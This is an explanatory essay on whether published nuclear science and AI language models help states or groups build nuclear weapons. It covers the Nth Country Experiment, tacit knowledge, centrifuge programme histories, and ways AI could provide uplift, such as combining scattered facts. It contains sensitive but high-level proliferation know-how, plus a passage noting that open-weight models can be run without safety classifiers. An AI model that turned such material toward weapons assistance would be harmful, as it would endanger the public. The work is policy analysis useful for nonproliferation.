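# Open Nuclear Science, AI and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons

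## What does it take to build a nuclear weapon, and where does knowledge come in?

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei in a fast chain reaction. More advanced designs add fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Scientists worked out the underlying physics in the 1930s and 1940s, and much of it is now available in libraries and online, along with decades of civilian research on reactors and their fuel. Large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code, can find, combine and explain that literature for anyone who asks.

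Experts disagree about whether AI will help more states, or even terrorist groups, get the bomb. Allison and Herzog (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI may soon replace the skilled people a weapons programme has always needed. The political scientist Montgomery expects the net effect of AI and other new technologies to be small, as he argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how much of the difficulty of building a weapon comes from the knowledge required, and on what kind of knowledge that is.

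### The stages of a weapons programme

Every programme needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a survey by the US Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, lists uranium ore and uranium oxide as widely available. But natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that a weapon needs, so a programme must either enrich the uranium or use it to make plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of that isotope, today usually with gas centrifuges. To make plutonium, a programme runs a reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and then separates the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

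Both routes need industrial plants, which account for most of the cost. The Office of Technology Assessment called the difficulty of obtaining the material "the greatest single obstacle most countries would face". It estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, assuming no international controls, and that a larger secret programme would cost 10 to 50 times as much, with no assurance of success. Iraq spent many billions of dollars on several enrichment methods at once and still had no weapon when the 1991 Gulf War exposed its programme.

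Those figures are more than thirty years old, and industrial plant may be less of a barrier than it was. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) cites the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s machine, as evidence that even developing countries may already have the technical ability they need.

Weaponization, the work of turning fissile material into a working device, depends more on people. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, expected it to be simple. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi write in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the design work would not be challenging enough. The laboratory grew to several thousand people, a large share of whom worked on engineering problems whose difficulty the physicists had underestimated. A newcomer today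 has the advantage of knowing that a bomb is possible, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a dedicated programme could reconstruct much of the secret design information, given time and money.

Delivery is the least demanding stage for a state that wants only a crude capability. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that they need little accuracy, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought most states able to build one could make their first small enough for a light aircraft or a short-range missile. A warhead that can reliably survive missile flight, or last years in storage, is much harder to build and again requires engineering experience.

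### Published, classified and never written down

Information runs through all of these stages, but it comes in three bodies that differ in how far a reader can get at them.

Published knowledge includes nuclear physics, reactor engineering, the chemistry of uranium and plutonium, and a good deal of history. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood before their first test that there was no essential "secret" they could keep to stop the bomb from spreading. Classified information is narrower and includes detailed designs and what the nuclear-armed states learned from decades of testing.

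The third body is tacit knowledge, which has never been written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as information in words or symbols that people can store, copy and pass on "by impersonal means", and tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgment that people gain by doing the work, or by working beside someone who has done it.

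Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers about it, yet laboratories elsewhere often could not build one without hiring somebody from Berkeley. Learning to design weapons also takes more than published papers. Dennis writes that the American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) suggests that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented.

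The line between tacit and explicit knowledge shifts over time, however. Dennis mentions the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that once worked only for the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it. Tacit knowledge also includes two different kinds of knowledge. One kind went unwritten because colleagues could ask each other. A patient expert could put it into words, and perhaps an AI model could too. The other kind is the feel for a material or a machine tool, which can't be learned by reading.

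Some of what experts bring to a weapons programme does seem possible to put into words. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that experienced foreign weapon scientists could speed up a programme "primarily by steering it away from unworkable designs", which they could do by giving advice. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it.

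### The treaty, the inspectors and the two kinds of builder

Governments built their controls around fissile material because it is scarce, whereas knowledge of the physics spreads. The legal basis for these controls is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. In return, the states that had exploded a device before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. This bargain is under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed text.

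The treaty also requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under these safeguards, the agency uses inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their formal objective is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights and dates from the reforms made after Iraq's secret programme was discovered.

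Inspectors can verify only the sites and material they can reach. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran because of the war there, and it later resumed with a single routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant, its director general told the board in June (IAEA, 2026). In November the agency still could not verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium and did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story published by Naharnet. Iranian members of parliament were meanwhile debating withdrawal from the treaty, according to the headline of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). War and politics caused this gap in the controls, and no new source of technical information contributed to it.

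A state can build the facilities it needs, but it has to pay for them and either hide them or accept the consequences. States often stop because they lose the will to continue. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored nuclear weapons and went no further, apparently because they lacked a clear motive.

A terrorist group has no realistic way to enrich uranium or run a reactor, so it would have to steal the material, buy it, or receive it from a state. Nicolò Miotto, writing for the European Leadership Network, judges that a nuclear weapon would be far harder for such a group to acquire than some chemical or biological weapons, and that the group's chances of success are low, though a state sponsor could raise them. Even perfect instructions are useless to a group without the material. If a group did obtain it, it would still have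 to turn it into a weapon, and the shortage of skilled people would then matter a great deal.

### The AI systems in question

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to predict what should come next. It can thereby answer questions, write summaries and produce working computer code. With suitable software, it can also search the web, run programs and carry out tasks that take many steps. Most people use the leading models through a company's website or app. The company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and add a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into benign and concerning ones.

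An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot see what users do with it or take it back. Classifiers offer little protection here because whoever runs the model can leave them out, as Stewart (2024) points out in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*.

### The worry as a chain of claims

The case for concern about AI and published nuclear science rests on four claims:

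1. The relevant science is in print.
2. AI makes it usable by more people.
3. Lack of information is a real bottleneck for some of those people.
4. As a result, more attempts succeed, or stay hidden for longer.

The claims must all be true of the same actor and the same piece of knowledge. For example, an AI model that teaches reactor physics very well does not help a government whose difficulty is machining parts.

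How much has been published varies by stage. Stewart thinks an outline of the steps, materials, equipment and expertise in a production process is probably already available in books and on the web, and in most cases he would not ask developers to suppress it. The worry has force only if the open literature also contains the engineering details that programmes actually fail on, or enough scattered pieces for someone to put them together. The physics easily meets that standard, but weapon engineering meets it much less clearly, because governments still keep much of the detail secret and some of it exists only as skill.

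To make this literature usable, an AI model has to help its user more than a search engine, a library and a hired graduate would. Researchers call this extra help uplift, and AI developers now test for it. The model also has to be right in a field where a novice cannot check its answers. Montgomery observes that mistakes in complex technologies are easy to make and hard to diagnose, so a confident error could delay a programme by months. Stewart asked in 2024 whether a model could hold and impart tacit knowledge or only repackage what was online, and left the question open. Models have improved enormously since then, so his doubts about their general competence are out of date, but that improvement does not settle whether they can impart tacit knowledge.

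Montgomery and his opponents disagree mainly about whether information is the bottleneck. His main evidence that it is not is the network of A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco for Pakistan's programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, described a design Urenco had abandoned, and did not explain the designers' choices. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines of their own took an average of two. Libya and Iran bought information and parts but lacked the infrastructure and trained people to use them.

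This is good evidence that blueprints alone are little help, but weaker evidence about AI, because a knowledgeable adviser could explain the missing reasons behind a design. Allison and Herzog expect models to supply those reasons, and think that states once put off by the complexity of a bomb may come to see it as feasible. They add that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people able to use it, and compare these people to the drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of Ukraine's military drone force. The comparison seems strained, because the hobbyists already had practical skill with the machines they would fly in war, while fluency with a chatbot brings no experience of handling plutonium. Information looks most like a bottleneck in two uncommon cases, a state with money and motive but a thin technical base, and a group that already holds fissile material.

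AI would help secret programmes succeed more often, or stay hidden longer, only if the time and staff it saves are not lost at another barrier and the people watching for such programmes fail to adapt. Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment and reprocessing tend to give off detectable emissions or need large facilities, whereas weaponization can take place in small laboratories. AI advice on weaponization would therefore help where inspectors see least, but a programme normally has to get through enrichment or reprocessing first. Secret centrifuge plants could weaken that protection, since Kemp considers them enormously difficult to detect. Writing about chemical and biological plots, Miotto notes that people who search for instructions online or consult middlemen leave traces for the police, and that a model that answers in private removes some of those contacts. However, Montgomery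 notes that the discovery of new paths to the bomb has often led governments to tighten their controls, and that AI can also help analysts find hidden sites.

### How far is nuclear information "unregulated"?

Some of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is open, but some is among the most tightly regulated information there is. US law treats information about weapon design and the production of fissile material as Restricted Data, which is secret unless the government declassifies it. Export controls also apply to technical assistance with weapons-related and dual-use (both civilian and military) technology. Stewart thinks an LLM's help to a foreign national could breach these controls.

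Most nuclear science can be published freely, including some work on sensitive subjects. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment found that more than a dozen states without nuclear weapons were openly pursuing laser enrichment of uranium. IAEA inspectors check material and facilities, not journal articles. Facts that are harmless individually can also reveal something sensitive when combined, which specialists call the compilation problem. Rules that apply to one document at a time handle this problem badly, and language models are good at combining documents.

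## Is published knowledge enough to build a weapon?

In the 1960s, long before language models, three young physicists combined unclassified publications into a design for an atomic bomb, and an experienced weapons designer later told them it would have worked. Their experiment is the best evidence that published knowledge provides much of what a weapon builder needs. But several national weapons programmes had money, published science and even another country's blueprints, and still took decades or failed.

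### Designing a bomb from the open literature

After France tested its first bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry less about which country would be next and more about an indefinite number of others, the "Nth countries". President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. From May 1964 to April 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" to design a bomb from unclassified sources alone, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

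The laboratory first chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at Livermore. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, one that would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs even if it built only a few. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid all classified information. A committee of laboratory staff followed their progress and communicated with them only in writing, because even a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track. The physicists still needed security clearances, because their own work could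 produce secrets. Under a doctrine known as "born secret", Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in 1966. They chose the more difficult of the two types of bomb that the United States used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two critics of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, said that a real government might have cared more about quick results. Dobson and Selden held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, but they did not learn whether the design was sound until after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the project's report, then told them that the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It was too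 big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

According to the National Security Archive, the Energy Department declassified some of the team's summary report in 1995 but withheld the major conclusions, most of the design, and the bibliography of unclassified publications. Frank told audiences at the time that they could repeat only two facts outside the room: the team had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. The legible passages show that Dobson and his colleagues thought their fission design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which also uses fusion, without testing. They compared themselves with the wartime physicists at Los Alamos, who had far more people and experience, and listed as their own advantages the knowledge that a bomb could be built and the large literature published since 1945.

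The experiment tested only design. The team assumed that its imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops, and a costing appendix listed plutonium production as the main expense. Nobody made any parts, so the experiment did not show how machinists with no experience of the materials would have managed with the drawings. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have done as well, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory selected its people strictly and these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory. Their report includes a section on possible security leaks there and in the open literature, but the section's substance is still secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much working there helped.

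Nine years later, in 1976, the Princeton physics undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips repeated part of the exercise by writing a paper that set out a bomb design based on public information. By Phillips's later account, the physicist Freeman Dyson, who held a security clearance, agreed to advise him on the condition that Dyson would tell him nothing that wasn't in a physics library. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. They also quote Phillips's reasoning: "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". He wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better, which suggests that he too saw the material as the main obstacle.

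Phillips's paper is much weaker evidence than the Livermore report. Officials classified it because they considered the contents sensitive, but they might also have classified a design that would fizzle. Nobody built his device or the hydrogen bomb whose workings the journalist Howard Morland pieced together three years later. A paper design describes parts and how they fit together. To turn it into a device, people have to obtain the material, make the parts accurately, and recognise when something does not behave as they calculated. The question is how much of that work they can also learn from print.

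### What blueprints leave out

Frank doubted that they could learn much of it that way. In his briefings he recalled the post-war belief that a few pieces of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would expect knowledge and understanding to be much harder to transfer. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi developed this intuition into a full argument, based on the recollections of weapon designers and the history of the programmes that followed the Manhattan Project.

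Designers described their central skill as judgement. They rely on computer simulations, but these are approximate. Dennis, drawing on MacKenzie and Spinardi and on the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, reports that 10 to 30 percent of American nuclear tests served to check the simulations, and that designers were often happy if a result came within 25 percent of the prediction. Designers therefore have to judge whether a seemingly minor change will matter in a way that the simulations miss. They learn to do this over years of proposing ideas and having senior colleagues criticise them, so much of the knowledge belongs to a group, and a newcomer could not get all of it by hiring one member.

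The historical evidence comes from weapons programmes that already had explicit knowledge of how to build a bomb. Soviet scientists had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied on the Manhattan Project, and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain had Fuchs himself, along with other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but built a somewhat different device. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and highly enriched uranium from China in 1982, but Dennis thinks this did little to speed up its programme. When the United States founded Livermore as a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device.

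The Livermore case is better evidence than the Soviet one about how hard design is. The Soviet Union spent most of its four years building a nuclear industry, which no blueprint could have supplied, and it did end up with a working bomb. Livermore's staff had the documents and a rich country behind them, but they were deliberately trying new materials and methods. A newcomer content with a 1945 design has an easier task, the one Dobson and Selden chose at the same laboratory twelve years later. It is quite possible that published knowledge is enough for a crude first design and that even the classified archive is not enough for an original one.

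Disarmament researchers have since used MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that this erosion would offer limited protection, since three people with a good library worked out the basic design in about three person-years. Manufacturing and testing skills might take much longer to rebuild, but a government could start rebuilding them knowing that the bomb had worked before.

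The designers' testimony also calls for caution. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observes that people can always dispute how much tacit knowledge matters, and that their disagreements tend to follow their interests. A weapons laboratory that wants to keep its staff and budget benefits from the belief that nobody could replace its experts. The belief may still be true, but the laboratory's interest in it makes the record of actual programmes more valuable than the designers' recollections.

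### Why later programmes took longer

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Hymans examined 17 national projects and found that later ones were slower than earlier ones. If a shortage of published knowledge had held programmes back, each generation of builders should have been faster than the last, because more was in print. Some experts think builders have become faster. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialized and determined society could have a bomb in less than three years.

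| Start of project | Projects | Succeeded by the time of his study | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3, with Iran undecided | about 17 years |

Hymans measures the time from a government's decision to pursue the bomb to its first successful explosion or, in rare cases, to when it fields weapons without a test. He counts North Korea's 2006 test as a failure, so he dates its success to 2009. The later average rests on only three countries, whose times vary widely: South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Hymans concedes that the data are "hardly unimpeachable", because states hide their programmes and scholars classify them differently, but he reports that other lists show the same trend. The drop in the success rate seems the more reliable of the two findings, since it does not depend on an average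 of three countries.

Hymans attributes the trend to management. In states with strong professional bureaucracies, he argues, leaders let scientists organise their own work. Most of the recent attempts have come from states where power is personal, and in his account leaders there interfere, threaten and change course. He rejects the obvious technical explanations. Experience does not explain the trend, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began with almost none and finished quickly, while most countries that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years. The choice between uranium and plutonium does not explain it either, because neither route has proved much faster.

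*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013) summarises the main example, Iraq. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took charge of a project that was slowly starting to make progress. He replaced its enrichment method with centrifuges, bought equipment on the black market, where foreign governments could notice, and set deadlines his scientists could not meet. By the end of the 1991 war the centrifuges had produced no enriched uranium. Juan Perón fared worse in Argentina, where he alienated the country's physicists and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian fraudster who claimed to have nuclear secrets. In China, by contrast, Nie Rongzhen was free to run the project professionally, and it succeeded.

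The reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a discussion of the book, accept the trend, but two of them doubt the explanation. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union was a personal dictatorship and had the second-fastest programme in history. China fits the theory only if good management can also appear in a badly governed state. He thinks Hymans dismissed other causes too quickly, such as how urgently leaders wanted the bomb. Gaurav Kampani notes that Saddam left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they made little progress. Iraq also lacked skilled technical staff and had a weak industrial base. Kampani asks why Iraq's missile and chemical weapons programmes succeeded if its form of government ruined its nuclear project.

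If bad management alone stopped Iraq, better technical information would have made little difference. Kampani's objection matters here because such information might have helped if Iraq also had too few people who understood the work. The timing also complicates Hymans's argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the year at which Hymans divides his cases, and many later programmes had to hide from inspectors and buy equipment in secret. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans agrees that export controls and inspections have had an impact in recent years, but he still attributes most of the slowdown to the states themselves.

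Montgomery gives tacit knowledge a larger role. *Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) reviews the technical progress of Iran, North Korea and Libya and finds that none of them had been able to cut development times significantly, even though they traded technology with one another and with Pakistan. It argues that the three depended on the more experienced states at the centre of the network because they lacked tacit knowledge, and that governments that want to break up the network should concentrate on those states. In a project summary on the Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery* page, he goes further and says that every country has taken longer than the Manhattan Project because ideas and equipment are hard to move from one setting to another. The comparison is a little unfair to later programmes, since few countries could match what the United States spent in wartime, however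 much they knew.

### How programmes get their people

Countries that succeeded in building nuclear weapons, or came close, almost always staffed their programmes with their own citizens and sent part of the first generation abroad for training, Alisa Carrigan wrote in Physics Today in 2007. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unemployed weapon scientists would sell their services to Libya, North Korea or Pakistan, but Carrigan observed that this exodus never happened. Her model case is South Africa, whose scientists learned the theory at home in the 1950s and then worked in European and American laboratories, mostly on peaceful technology. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan wanted governments to monitor who comes in for training as carefully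 as they monitor departing weapon scientists.

Her rule that successful programmes almost never recruit foreigners has at least one possible exception. Dennis, citing a 2011 IAEA report and commentary on it, writes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about specialised electronics. The value of foreign training is also disputed. Hymans argues that it can slow down a badly run state's nuclear programme, because the best scientists see better laboratories abroad and stay there, as many Yugoslavs did. Fuhrmann, whose own book argues that peaceful nuclear assistance helps countries towards the bomb, replies that it is hard to find a second case like Yugoslavia and that India clearly benefited. Fuhrmann's argument is stronger on the evidence in their exchange, since a country that sends students abroad may lose some of them, but one that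 sends none gets no foreign-trained scientists at all.

In Carrigan's best-known example, Iran had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, but many of its machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. Its engineers eventually found the cause without going abroad. Technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands instead of fabric gloves, and traces of sweat were enough to upset the balance. Carrigan estimates that the mistake destroyed a number of machines and probably wasted weeks of work.

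The Iranian physicist Shariati (2008), in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, used Carrigan's story of the gloves against her, arguing that the knowledge was no longer tacit once she had published it. He saw no permanent sharp line between tacit and explicit knowledge, so a government that wanted to stop the spread of tacit knowledge would also have to control books, journals and conferences. Shariati called this a "Knowledge Nonproliferation Treaty" and thought that it would divide humanity into two classes. He also thought it would fail, because the Iranian engineers had produced their knowledge themselves.

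Shariati put the argument in terms of three probabilities: K(T), that a country has the necessary knowledge and technology before a date T; H(T), that it has the weapon by then; and U(T), that it has used it by then. Restrictions on study abroad might lower K for a while, but K rises anyway as science advances worldwide. H and U depend heavily on regional tensions, so he would have governments work on those. Shariati suggests that H and U might not rise with time, but the chance that something happens before a given date can never fall as the date moves later. He should have used the chance in any one year. A more serious problem is his claim that every country with enough motivation has succeeded. Hymans's list, published four years later, includes six abandoned or failed projects, and Shariati could only answer that all six lacked motivation. Neither problem affects his point about the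 gloves, which is more important for judging what a text can teach.

### Centrifuges and the meaning of success

Kemp, a physicist and former adviser to the US State Department, makes the strongest historical case against the importance of tacit knowledge. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues examined the history of 21 gas centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concludes that technology was a barrier in the 1950s, when the necessary tools were state of the art, but that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. By his count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources" (Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). Kemp also draws support from previously secret studies by the American and British governments.

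This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a newcomer needs years of training under an expert. Small teams with modest resources often worked out for themselves how to make a demanding machine run, and the basic version does not require foreign help or materials that export controls could block. The glove story fits Kemp's account rather well, because the Iranians lacked a piece of practical knowledge, lost some time, and then found it.

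Kemp and Hymans still agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Kemp says the one hard part left is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thinks Libya and possibly Iraq failed at this. He expects only a small subset of future builders to fail in the same way, while Hymans expects most to. They differ partly because they study different countries. Kemp's sample includes well-organised states such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Hymans studies only states that decided to build the bomb, and since 1970 most of those have been badly governed. Nearly all states could be capable of building a centrifuge even if the few that want a bomb tend to organise the work badly.

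They also measure different things. Kemp counts a country as successful once it has a centrifuge suitable for making weapon material. Hymans requires an explosion or a fielded weapon, which also takes an enrichment plant that runs reliably for months and all the work of weaponization. Pakistan, for example, took six years to complete its eventual centrifuge, by Kemp's estimate, but 18 to get a weapon, by Hymans's count. Montgomery asks whether outside help made a programme faster, so a country can eventually get the bomb and still support his case. MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly ask whether builders could copy earlier work or had to rediscover much of it, and by that standard even the quick Soviet success supports their argument. At Livermore in 1967, an expert only had to find the design credible.

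The findings conflict much less under these definitions. Published knowledge has been enough for excellent physicists to design a crude fission weapon on paper. Many countries have developed centrifuges, though they relied on their own experiments as well as on publications. No case in this literature shows anyone going from published sources to a finished weapon without a long period of practical work. There is even less evidence about terrorist groups, because none of these studies covers one that had fissile material. Looking back after the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought that a terrorist group could build a weapon if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

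### Why the missing knowledge is missing

Knowledge may be missing from print for different reasons, and the reason affects how a builder could get it. Some of it is in secret government documents. Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the real secrets of the Manhattan Project, and the simulation codes and test results of the later Cold War are also secret. A builder can get such knowledge by spying, as the Soviet Union did, or can try to work it out again. The Nth Country team worked out a first fission design but judged that it could not work out a thermonuclear one without tests. Secrecy therefore seems to protect knowledge of advanced weapons considerably better than knowledge of crude ones.

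Other knowledge is missing because nobody bothered to write it down. The need for gloves is one example. Another is the designers' reasons for their choices, which were missing from the centrifuge plans that A.Q. Khan took from Urenco. A newcomer can usually discover such things by trial and error, but this breaks machines and takes weeks, and a programme may have to do it many times. Someone who already knows can save that time with a single sentence. If AI can supply tacit knowledge, as Allison and Herzog expect, it would supply this kind most easily.

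Weapon builders also rely on skills they cannot put into words, such as a machinist's feel for an unfamiliar metal or a designer's sense that a small change will cause trouble. In DNA copying, a machine replaced the skill known as "golden hands". The nearest equivalent in weapon design is the simulation code, but the best codes are secret, and their developers needed explosive tests to find out where they go wrong.

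Past failures are hard to sort this way. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge covers both the glove and the machinist's touch. Livermore's designers had the secret documents in 1952, so secrecy did not cause their two failed tests. But nobody can now establish whether they lacked years of practice or only a brief warning from a colleague at Los Alamos. Iran's centrifuge failures would also have seemed to come from a lack of skill if the engineers had never found the cause.

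## How could AI make published nuclear science more useful to a weapon builder?

AI could help a weapon builder in seven main ways: finding and translating scattered literature, combining facts from many sources, tutoring, diagnosing failures, writing and running simulations, deriving unpublished results, and planning purchases or concealment. Most of these replace work that people do by reading, talking or calculating. None of them supplies fissile material, and only diagnosing failures helps with workshop work, where several past programmes stalled.

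There are hardly any historical cases, so much of the evidence is expert opinion. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year gathering weapons specialists' views through surveys, interviews and a workshop. They expect AI to make some work on nuclear weapons more efficient over the next five to ten years, but not to enable many new builders to make a bomb.

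### Finding, translating and explaining the literature

Someone collecting nuclear literature by hand has to know where to look, read several languages and recognise which papers matter. A language model with web search can do much of this in hours. Stewart expected such help to matter little because the information is probably in books already. That may be true, but gathering it still takes work. A government can assign ten graduates to that work, but a small group that has to keep its interest secret would find it much harder.

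Searching published sources faster does not make them more reliable. They contain mistakes and abandoned designs, and a programme can lose a lot of time by relying on these, as A.Q. Khan's centrifuge plans show.

A model can also explain a paper at the level of a reader who could not follow it alone, answer questions and go back over the mathematics as often as necessary. This replaces part of a university course, which countries with little technical expertise have often had to get by sending students abroad. It does not replace the time those students spent in foreign laboratories, which Carrigan thought essential to South Africa's success.

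Bajema and Zarka warn that models sometimes give plausible but false answers, which users without expertise struggle to recognise. Models have become more reliable, but beginners still have no good way to find the remaining errors. Many of the experts they interviewed went further, saying that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably in no position to use the answers. That seems true of a lone amateur, but a government training its first hundred nuclear engineers has many basic questions and may well have the means to act on the answers.

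### Combining harmless facts

People have always been able to piece together something sensitive from harmless facts, which is known as the compilation problem. This takes patience and a good memory, but an AI model can read far more than any analyst.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes two meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, who generally saw this ability as the main risk. They were concerned more with protecting nuclear material and power plants than with weapon design. The public licence applications, environmental assessments and court cases about a civilian nuclear site are too numerous and technical for most people to draw conclusions from. A model could process all of them, and might even help with "filling in" passages that officials had blacked out. Some of the experts were unsure how much the newest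 models add, because software for sifting large amounts of data has existed for years. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a summary from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is similarly cautious and treats AI as a possible accelerator of existing threats to nuclear facilities.

A harmless experiment shows that a model can also combine facts during training, before anyone asks it a question. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) started with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on an enormous amount of text. They trained it further on statements giving the distance and direction between known cities and a place with a meaningless label, such as "City 50337". In one case the label stood for Paris. No statement named the hidden city or its country. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city could not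 reveal the answer, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

Distances from several known cities can together locate the hidden city, though each distance reveals very little alone. One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around a known one. A second distance, from another known city, narrows the location to at most two points, and a third usually shows which is right.

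The researchers trained the model on about 5,000 statements of distance for each of five hidden cities, then asked it to name the cities without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing. Ten separately trained copies named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. They also did better than chance at picking out the local food from the dishes of neighbouring countries, so they had connected the city's label to other things they had learned about the place.

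The Paris result may not carry over to weapon secrets, because the model already had plenty of information about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it, whereas a secret engineering detail would not be in its memory at all. Another of the team's experiments partly addresses this. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic rules could often write down the rule, even one such as "add 883" that probably didn't appear often in their earlier training data. These rules are still far simpler than anything in weapon engineering.

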